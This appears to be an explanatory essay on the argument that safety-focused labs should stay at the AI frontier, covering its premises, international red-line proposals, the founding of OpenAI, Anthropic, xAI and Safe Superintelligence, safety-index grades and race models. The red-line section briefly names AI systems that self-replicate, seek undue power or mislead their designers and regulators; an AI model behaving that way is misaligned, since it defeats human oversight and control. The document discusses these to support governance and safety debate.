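# The argument that safety-conscious AI labs must stay at the frontier

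## What the argument says and which red lines it meets

The frontier of AI consists of the most capable models at any given time and the few companies that build them. Several of the people who run these companies also say that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, addresses this apparent contradiction in *Claude’s Constitution*, a document describing the character and values it wants those models to have. The company calls building the technology "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground" to less careful developers.

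The frontier argument is the claim that a careful developer should keep advancing AI capabilities so that careless ones do not lead. Developers use it when they have to explain why they founded another lab, trained a stronger model or took a military contract. Lately it has also come up in disputes over whether the whole field should slow down.

Anthropic published the constitution on 22 January 2026 and explained in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the text is part of its training process. Claude is the document's primary audience, so Anthropic is making the case for building Claude to Claude itself. Anthropic grants that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure. The argument therefore concerns what a careful developer should do in a less than ideal situation, where others are already building AI. Anthropic adds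 that it still takes full responsibility for its actions. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* reports some readers' objection that Anthropic, given what it admits in the document, still owes an account of how it justifies its actions overall.

### Five premises

Written out, the argument needs five premises. "We" is whichever developer is speaking.

1. *Replaceability.* Someone will soon build powerful AI, whoever abstains.
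2. *Choice.* How dangerous that AI is depends on who builds it and how.
3. *Care.* We are more careful than our rivals.
4. *Influence.* Being at the frontier lets us lower the total risk.
5. *Net effect.* Our taking part does not raise that risk by more than we lower it.

If all five hold, a developer that fears catastrophe does better to build than to stand aside.

The constitution states replaceability as a condition, with an "if", and much depends on how strongly one reads it. It could mean only that somebody will build powerful AI eventually, which is a fairly modest claim, or that abstaining would not change the date, which is much bolder. If abstaining would in fact delay powerful AI by two years, losing that delay counts against taking part. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a position close to the bolder reading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026)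 reasons from a world with many actors able to build powerful AI and calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. These reasons bear more on whether a pause would be good than on whether anyone could bring one about.

Amodei defends the choice premise more fully. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on what developers do and is not fixed. Whether criminals can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds and tests. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can examine its inner workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. The premise would fail if nobody could make very capable AI safe, since it would then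 matter little who had it. Amodei accepts this, and writes that Anthropic would stop building if it ever stopped believing that safe AI was possible. That is a real stopping condition, though Anthropic itself would judge whether it had been met.

The care premise rests on a lab's own belief that its rivals would take fewer precautions. The belief may be right, but two labs can each hold it about the other. At least one of them is then wrong, yet both have a reason to hurry. As evidence of Anthropic's care, Amodei says the company has at many points given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is better evidence than a statement of intent, which requires no sacrifice. But it shows only how careful Anthropic is, and the premise also requires that other developers be less careful.

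Influence and net effect are easy to confuse. A developer can't establish its net effect by showing that its models are safer than its rival's, because net effect is the difference between the world with the developer in it and the world without. Let *R* be the probability of catastrophe if the developer abstains. Taking part raises that probability by *a*, which includes accidents and misuse involving the developer's own models and any extra speed it lends to everyone else. Taking part also lowers the probability by *b*, through better safety techniques, norms and laws. The probability becomes *R* + *a* − *b*, and the argument succeeds only if *b* is at least as large as *a*. The other four premises could all be true even if *a* were larger. Nobody can measure either quantity directly, which is one reason the dispute has lasted so long.

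### Get there first, set an example, stay close

People who use the frontier argument often have different things in mind, and the differences matter for what it can justify.

In one version of the argument, the careful developer should reach some decisive level of capability before a careless rival does, then use its lead (the time by which it is ahead of the next developer) to make the technology safe. This version justifies the most speed, but it also requires the most assumptions: that there is something like a finishing line, that crossing it first decides the outcome, and that the winner will still be careful after a hard race.

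In another version of the argument, a safety-conscious lab leads by example. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top", in which one developer shows that responsible practices are possible and something like market forces then pushes its rivals to match them. He says explicitly that he does not mean a race to finish safe AI before someone else finishes unsafe AI. He describes three ways the practices of one lab can affect the rest of the industry: other companies can adopt safety techniques once a lab publishes them; responsible practices attract the best staff, which puts pressure on competitors; and detailed public analyses of risk improve outside oversight.

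He gives hiring as an example. Many of the candidates who join Anthropic do so because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few such conversations, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He sometimes sees similar effects with customers and the press, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

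The mechanism is plausible and will be familiar to anyone who has recruited in a tight labour market, but the evidence here is one executive's recollection of his own company's success. Rivals who copy X to win back candidates have reason to copy the parts that candidates can see, and to do so while it requires little sacrifice. A better test of influence is whether rivals match a precaution that delays them by months or loses them a large customer.

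The example version also fits awkwardly with the care premise. Rivals have to be careless enough that leaving the field to them would be dangerous, yet responsive enough to imitate good conduct. A company can be both if its carelessness comes from competitive pressure rather than conviction, but this is less likely for a rival that has thought about the risks and considers them exaggerated. And if the race to the top succeeds completely, rivals become as careful as the developer that set the example, and that developer loses its special reason for staying at the frontier.

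In the most modest version of the argument, a careful developer only has to stay near enough to the frontier to study the models that matter, and be important enough for governments to listen to it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) emphasizes the research reason, while acknowledging that safety work on large models might itself speed up dangerous technology. Anthropic's constitution adds that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. A developer can do a good deal of this from second or third place. This version alone therefore cannot justify advancing the frontier, and a company that relies on it while releasing the strongest model in the world needs some other reason for doing so.

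Amodei rejects getting there first as an account of what Anthropic is doing, and defends the race to the top. He says the race to the top works even for a company that is not leading. A leader can pull others upward with more force, he says, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension, says that Anthropic has handled it imperfectly for six years, and believes that its record vindicates the strategy overall. His concession bears directly on the net-effect premise because, in the notation above, moving into the lead raises both *a* and *b*. Amodei thinks *b* has risen more. He may be right, but his concession means that a proponent can no longer treat the lead as simply good for safety.

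In his essay, he declines to argue that a company must get there first, but he does make that argument about countries. He writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI before others do. The two positions are consistent if states differ from one another in ways that companies do not. For instance, no one expects an authoritarian government to change its practices when it loses a job candidate. Even so, his reasoning about countries is that of a race to finish first, including what such a race requires.

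### The red lines

Other people worried about catastrophe have concluded instead that there are things nobody should build or do with AI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) defines red lines as specific, internationally agreed prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety led the campaign, which began at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to reach an agreement, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures signed, including 15 recipients of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Some signatories work at frontier labs, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer.

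The call endorses no particular red line. Its organisers offer examples and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. In March 2024, Chinese and Western experts at an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing issued a shorter and more definite list, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, they presented it the next day to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic. Besides the subjects below, the Beijing list covers AI systems that seek undue power and systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross another red line.

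The wording matters, because the two texts often draw a line on the same subject in different places.

The Beijing scientists would rule out any system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", including by creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability. The Global Call's example is a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". A lab whose managers sign off on a largely automated research programme might satisfy the Global Call's wording, but it is less clear that it would satisfy the Beijing wording, which requires people to assist as well as approve.

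On cyberattack, the IDAIS line forbids any system able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Because this limits capability, a developer could cross the line with a model it never released. The Global Call's example concerns "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure", and its organisers say this includes finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Because this example concerns uncontrolled release, a developer that kept a dangerous model behind strict access controls could argue that it had not crossed this line.

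The Beijing text would forbid systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design" weapons of mass destruction, and the Global Call gives the example of a ban on deploying systems that "facilitate the development" of them. Both also invoke the existing biological and chemical weapons conventions. Only the Global Call gives examples on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The first would prohibit deploying or using autonomous weapons "used for killing a human without meaningful human control and clear human accountability". The second would prohibit "the use of AI systems for social scoring and mass surveillance", which the organisers trace to a 2021 UNESCO recommendation that all 193 member states adopted.

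No international body enforces these lines or inspects developers for compliance, and no treaty penalises crossing one. Some national or regional law overlaps with them (the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses outright), and a UNESCO recommendation carries moral weight. IDAIS and the Global Call's organisers recognised this gap and proposed ways to enforce the lines. IDAIS called for governments to register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, to make access to world markets conditional on meeting common standards, and to require developers to demonstrate that their systems would not cross a line. The Global Call's organisers suggest a treaty, national regulators with powers to license and punish, and a verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

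Progress has been slow even where diplomats started early. In November 2026, after a week of UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, countries agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes the physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark complaining that states had settled for talk "for the 14th year". Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Three days later, with about five weeks left in the Global Call's timetable, the UN secretary-general urged countries to put AI safeguards in place within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

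Companies do have thresholds, which people often speak of as if they were red lines. A threshold is a capability level that a company names in its own safety policy and ties to safeguards. At the Seoul summit of 2024, leading developers promised to identify the points at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The IPU, the international organisation of national parliaments, describes the Global Call as seeking "categorical prohibitions". Unlike most thresholds, a categorical prohibition still applies after a company is satisfied with its mitigations. The company also writes the threshold, decides whether a model has reached it, and can revise it.

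The Global Call's organisers say, rather generously, that company frameworks have already begun to put red lines into operation. They cite OpenAI's undertaking to halt further development of models with critical cyber-offence capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is a serious promise, but OpenAI set the condition for resuming development itself, and the organisers add that companies' definitions would need harmonising and strengthening.

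### The puzzle

According to the frontier argument, the more dangerous a capability is, the worse it would be for a careless rival to have it alone, and so the stronger the case for a careful developer to get it too. This gives a developer that fears catastrophe a reason to continue past red lines that one would expect it to be the first to respect, even if nobody enforced them.

If a red line bound everyone, no rival would take the place of a company that stopped, so the replaceability claim would be false. This resolves part of the puzzle. A senior employee of a frontier company can consistently sign the Global Call and keep working there, because he can think both that everyone should stop and that stopping alone achieves nothing. For a similar reason, Amodei can consistently support both legislation to govern the pace of frontier development and his company's strategy.

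The harder part concerns the period before enforcement, and enforcement has not yet begun. A red line that holds "under any circumstances" makes no exception for cases where a rival will cross it anyway, but the frontier argument relies largely on such cases. Anthropic's constitution sets a few rules of this kind for Claude, including that it should never give significant help to a bioweapons attack. Anthropic explains that firm rules make most sense when errors are very serious, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. It is hard to see why those reasons should apply to a model and not to a company under commercial pressure. The best reply is probably that a company's restraint binds only that company and may move the dangerous work elsewhere. The strength of this reply again depends on replaceability.

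Each premise needs to be tested separately against cases. The founding of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence tests the premise about care, since each new lab implies a judgement on the existing ones. Formal models of racing a careless rival help to show how large a difference in care the net-effect premise requires. Company safety policies test influence, because rivals may or may not match a burdensome precaution. Automated AI research is the hardest case for the net-effect premise, because a developer's own progress there directly speeds up further progress. Dangerous cyber capabilities test the premise about choice, in particular whether a careful release leaves the world safer than a careless one would have. Refusing a military contract is a very direct test of replaceability. Rivalry with China tests care again, this time between states. The pauses of 2026 bear on both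 replaceability and influence, since a rival can respond to a pause by overtaking or by slowing down as well.

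## The founding of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Anyone who starts an AI company for the sake of safety has to believe that the existing companies are not careful enough. OpenAI was founded in response to Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, as did Elon Musk, who later started xAI, and Ilya Sutskever, who started Safe Superintelligence. These founders also had to believe that another competitor would not make the others rush, or that the good they did would outweigh the harm from rushing.

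### Someone other than Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles messages made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's own posts.

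In his email, Altman states the replaceability premise and implies the care premise by naming Google. The word "first" makes this the version of the frontier argument in which the careful developer has to win. A month later he proposed that the new organisation's mission be to "create the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement". A nonprofit would own the technology, and five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use it in doubtful cases. By November he was planning bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

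Altman gave no reason in that first email for thinking Google would be careless, but Musk later gave one under oath. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that Google's co-founder Larry Page dismissed the risks of AI in 2015 and called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that remark. He was suing OpenAI when he testified, and Page was not there to give his side. But Musk's private messages from the founding period suggest that the worry was real. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that he feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The emails are good evidence of what the founders believed about Google, but they don't include the comparison between Google's safety practices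 and anyone else's that the care premise would need.

Within two years the founders had begun to distrust one another for similar reasons. In September 2017 Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman objected to a proposed company structure that could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work). They wrote that they shared Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, might create an AI dictatorship, and that it would therefore be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator. In the same message they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was his main motivation. Musk left the following year.

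Musk's lawsuit did not establish whether OpenAI had stayed true to its founding purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* notes that the jury made no finding that OpenAI had acted lawfully. It also reports OpenAI's reply that Musk, as the owner of xAI, had a commercial motive to damage OpenAI. According to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that Musk had agreed by 2018 that the lab probably needed a for-profit arm.

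### Three more companies

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Their fullest statement of purpose, *Core views on AI safety*, came two years later, so it may reflect some hindsight. In it, Anthropic says that safety research on frontier models needs an institution that can "both work with large models and prioritize safety". This implies that its founders did not think OpenAI was such an institution, although the statement does not criticise OpenAI by name.

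Anthropic gives four reasons why small models are not enough for safety research. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to correct its answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how safety properties change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will have to come from large models. All four reasons support having access to strong models, but none requires selling them.

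Anthropic also considered the possibility that its bet would fail because making advanced AI safe was practically impossible. In that case, it said, its job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that others could stop dangerous development. It said it should act as though this might be the situation until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. This is a demanding standard, but Anthropic did not specify in the essay what evidence would be sufficient, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the company is meeting it.

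Musk's case for xAI was closer to Altman's 2015 email. In March 2023 he incorporated xAI and signed an open letter asking labs to pause training the strongest models for six months. Introducing the company that July, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. He thought an AI that was deeply curious about the universe would be safe because it would find humanity interesting and want to keep it around. This is a conjecture, and curiosity does not guarantee good treatment, since scientists are also curious about the mice they experiment on. When he launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said he thought advanced AI would probably be good for humanity, and that if it was not, he would at least like to be alive to see it. With that remark he abandoned the frontier argument, which justifies building AI only as a way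 of making catastrophe less likely.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. They promised a single product, safe superintelligence, and a business model that would keep their work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". They planned to sell nothing before then, but they were still competing on research, because they also planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. In November 2025 Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that staying out of the market spares a lab some difficult trade-offs. But he now saw two reasons why the company might depart from this plan and release something earlier: superintelligence might take a long time, and there is value in letting the world see powerful AI at work.

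People who had helped to found, fund or run OpenAI went on to start Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. This matters for the net-effect premise because a careful developer, besides joining the field itself, trains the staff and attracts the investors who make the next competitor possible. A defender could reply that people who leave when standards slip are showing the care that the argument calls for. That may be true, at least of Anthropic's founders, though Musk's motives are more mixed. But a founder who gives this reply has to admit that a company started for the sake of safety can lose the confidence of its safety-minded staff within five or six years, and then explain why the new company will do better.

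### Whether the newcomers sped up the race

OpenAI's founders were warned early on that starting the lab might do harm. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted wrote to Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its research openly was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever replied that the lab would become less open as it got closer to building AI. Two years later Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, warned that Google could copy any published advance and apply it at a scale OpenAI could not afford. He wrote that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept publishing, it might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free.

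OpenAI could address Karpathy's problem by ceasing to publish or by becoming large enough to compete, and it eventually did a good deal of both. The *OpenAI Email Archives* show that the founders felt pressure to grow even before the launch, when Musk wanted to announce a billion dollars of funding because a hundred million would sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. The day after the launch, expecting DeepMind to make counteroffers, OpenAI raised each founding member's salary from $175,000 to $275,000. By July 2017, Sutskever thought that a lab building safe AGI needed to achieve the best results in the field every year, go from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors as soon as possible, and have "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

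In January 2018, Brockman wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. He wanted the lab to keep other developers honest "via leading by example", an idea similar to the "race to the top" that Amodei described some years later. In the same email, he proposed growing OpenAI from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. These messages show that OpenAI had concluded it could have little influence unless it grew about as fast as it could, though they do not prove that Google moved any faster because of OpenAI.

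OpenAI's language models provide better evidence of an effect on others. Anthropic's essay says that in 2019 several of its future founders worked out scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more computing power and data, and that the same team led the effort to train GPT-3. Karen Hao, in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), reports that Amodei urged OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible but not to release them immediately, so as to lengthen its lead. But OpenAI published the method and sold access to GPT-3 in 2020. According to Hao, DeepMind then put more resources into large language models. Google's leaders, however, rejected a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only when ChatGPT alarmed them.

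Hao concludes that no other company would have spent so heavily on scaling without OpenAI's example. Her reporting on who decided what is detailed, and she had access to many of the people involved. Her claim about what would otherwise have happened is weaker, as such claims always are. Google had invented the transformer, the design GPT-3 uses, and already had its own large language models. It might have scaled them up a year or two later for its own reasons. Even so, a year or two is a long time in this field, and the stronger version of the replaceability argument assumes no delay at all.

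### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic's one clear act of restraint in this period was holding back the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research instead of releasing. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and won most of the public's attention. In March 2023, when it had begun to offer Claude to customers, Anthropic explained that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. This account is Anthropic's own, but the long delay between training and release is consistent with it, and the decision plainly hurt the company commercially.

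Anthropic's decision did not keep chatbots from the public for long, as OpenAI released ChatGPT within months, in November 2022. A year later, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was developing a chatbot and told staff to release one within weeks, using a model they already had. If that is right, Anthropic's unreleased model helped bring about ChatGPT's release. This complicates the episode as an example of replaceability, in which one developer's restraint seems pointless because another releases something similar.

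The report relies on interviews with current and former employees, most of them unnamed. OpenAI's executives also told staff that a public release would show them how people used such a system before they launched GPT-4. Nobody outside the company can say how much each reason mattered. Since OpenAI already had the underlying model, the rumour may have brought the release forward by only a few months. But it shows that a new lab can speed up its rivals without releasing anything, as long as they believe it might, which is a risk founders tend to overlook.

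People disagree about whether Anthropic promised never to lead. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said he understood the company to have a policy of not advancing the frontier, according to people who saw the statement before he deleted it. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled getting a similar impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022, that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only models weaker than the best already available. Some Anthropic employees have replied that this was a strategic priority at the time and never an explicit commitment.

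The first two public versions of Claude fitted the policy that Moskovitz and Branwen described, but Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and presented as the best model available on many tests, did not. No one has produced a written promise. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic said only that it did not wish to advance the rate of capabilities progress, generally did not publish capabilities research, and tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. Two people's memories are reasonable evidence that Amodei gave them this impression, but poor evidence of his exact words. Whatever he said, an investor or recruit who relied on the impression was relying on a policy that the company could drop without announcing it.

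### An outside measure of care

Founders' opinions of their rivals are weak evidence of who is more careful. The closest thing to an independent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey it sent them. Seven experts graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4.0 and an F zero.

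| Company | Overall grade | Score, July 2026 | Score, July 2025 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | not graded | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 | D | F |
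| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F | F |

On these grades Anthropic is the most careful of the nine, as its founders hoped. But it leads OpenAI by only 0.38 points and Google DeepMind by 0.65, and it falls 1.34 points short of an A. OpenAI, which Altman and Musk created so that Google would not be the first to develop advanced AI, scores only 0.27 points above Google's lab. xAI scores far below both Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which Musk had accused of betraying safety or the public. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. Safe Superintelligence is not in the index, so its claim to be more careful remains untested.

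Existential safety, which covers preparation for losing control of very capable AI, is the area closest to the worry that led people to found these companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ in it. If those grades are roughly right, the care premise gives Anthropic little reason to prefer itself to OpenAI in the area where care matters most.

The grades are only a rough guide to how careful a company is. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing and only four concern existential safety, so a company can raise its grade a good deal by publishing more. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and Mistral said the framework did not suit the way it develops its openly downloadable models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not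 certify how safely any model performs in use. These limitations could easily account for the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, though they seem unlikely to account for the two points between Anthropic and xAI.

### Would the leaders have been worse without them?

In their defense, the founders can reasonably argue that without OpenAI, Google might have kept most of the talent, hardware and advanced models, and outsiders would have had little to compare it with. Without close rivals, Google could have moved more slowly, but nobody could have made it spend the extra time on safety, and employees worried about safety would have had nowhere else to go. The new labs also gave safety researchers a place to work on large models, and gave the older labs competitors who could embarrass them. After Anthropic published a safety policy, several other companies adopted their own.

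The changes since the previous summer offer this reply some support. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) put Anthropic 0.54 points ahead of OpenAI and 0.88 ahead of Google DeepMind. Both gaps have since narrowed because the followers improved, as one would expect if Anthropic's example were leading them to improve. However, the institute used a different set of indicators in each edition, so small changes may mean nothing. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable. Companies may well be converging on both better documents and weaker pledges.

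In Amodei's account of the race to the top, rivals improve because they lose recruits to a more careful lab. If so, the companies that hire from the same pool should improve most on these scores. xAI recruits from the same pool as Anthropic, but its score fell by 0.58 points. Z.ai, a Chinese company that presumably loses few candidates to Anthropic, rose by 0.26, about as much as Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute attributes Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation, and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. One year of scores from a changing index is not conclusive, but so far legal pressure explains them at least as well as the influence of a more careful lab does.

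Company records would help more. If Google planned in 2021 and 2022 to release a public chatbot within a year or so, then OpenAI's entry sped up AI development only slightly. If Google had no such plan, OpenAI probably sped it up by years. Budgets would show whether OpenAI and Google spent more on safety after Anthropic did something admirable, or only after an accident or a new law. Companies rarely publish such records. OpenAI's founding emails became public mostly because two of its founders ended up in court.

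## Models and an experiment on racing a careless rival

Under the frontier argument, a developer should compare the risk of going ahead with the risk of standing aside. An example with invented numbers helps show what the comparison depends on.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to cross a red line. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it crosses and at 30% if its rival does, because it thinks the rival is careless. If the developer abstains, it expects an 80% chance that the rival will cross. (These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.) Abstaining therefore carries a risk of 0.8 × 30%, or 24%.

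The risk of crossing depends on what the rival does next. If crossing somehow stops the rival, the risk is only 10%, and the developer does better to cross. But if the rival crosses just as often as before, the world faces both dangers. Assuming they are independent, the chance of escaping both is 0.9 × 0.76, so the risk of catastrophe is 31.6%. The developer is equally careful in both cases, so the difference in risk comes from its influence over the rival.

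To break even, crossing must lower the rival's probability of crossing from 80% to about 52%. That is a large effect for one company to have on another, and a developer that relies on it should be able to explain how it would happen. The developer might take customers and revenue from the rival, or find evidence that persuades a government to intervene, but it might also just show the rival that crossing is possible.

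| Developer's own risk | Rival's risk | Abstain | Cross, and the rival stops | Cross, and the rival crosses as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 24% | 10% | 31.6% |
| 20% | 60% | 48% | 20% | 58.4% |
| 5% | 15% | 12% | 5% | 16.4% |
| 25% | 25% | 20% | 25% | 40% |

A developer that thought AI was twice as dangerous, both in its own hands and in its rival's, would compare a 48% risk from holding back with a 20% risk from crossing. One that thought AI was half as dangerous would compare 12% with 5%. Both would still cross if they thought this would stop the rival, because the choice depends only on the ratio between the two dangers. Crossing looks safer whenever the developer's own risk is less than 80% of its rival's. So a sincere belief that AI may be catastrophic is not enough to make a developer hold back. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, tries to explain a similar pattern between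 states, in which the United States and China speed up their investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe.

The last row of the table shows the case where the developer is wrong about itself and both developers are equally dangerous, at 25% each. Abstaining then carries a 20% risk, and crossing carries a 25% risk even if the rival stops. The developer should abstain, but it doesn't know this, and the rival may have made the same mistake in reverse, estimating its own risk at 10% and the developer's at 30%. Each may then cross to forestall the other, and each will take the other's crossing as proof that it judged the other correctly. If both cross, the risk is about 44%. This can happen without either being dishonest or reckless. It is also plausible that the two are equally dangerous, since the Future of Life Institute's graders gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same D+ for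 existential safety.

### If the rival would have waited

The 80% in this example represents the replaceability premise. If the rival's probability of crossing were only one third, abstaining and crossing would each carry a 10% risk, and if it were lower still, abstaining would be safer. That probability also depends partly on what the rival expects the developer to do.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, argues that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only for people who think catastrophe rather unlikely. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building AI whether or not the other side does, even though both would prefer that neither built it. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each side prefers to hold back as long as it is confident that the other will too.

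Let *W* be the value of winning the race with safe AI, *D* the badness of doom, and *p* the probability that whoever builds first causes doom. If the rival is building, doom has probability *p* whichever side wins, so only the wish to win affects the choice, and the developer builds. If the rival is holding back, building is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* and holding back is worth zero, so the developer prefers to hold back if *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10% for someone who considers doom nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

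Shared fear can therefore deter a developer only if it expects its rival to hold back. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more, which puts them at or above the threshold on the nine-to-one assumption. One commenter objected that a leader who hopes AI will save him from ageing and death may value winning far more than this, and a larger *W* does raise the threshold. The author also assumes that both sides are equally likely to cause doom, which leaves out the care premise. A careless rival gives the developer a further reason to build if the rival is building, but not if it would have waited.

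### How much safety a lead can buy

So far the rival's carelessness has been a fixed number, but real developers choose how careful to be, partly based on what the others are doing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of this.

In one model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a fixed capability and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Enmity ranges from 0 (a team does not mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as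 a disaster).

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team must set its own below *s* − Δ to overtake it. Winning at just under that level is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. The second team therefore gains by overtaking only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1, and wins. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

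For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

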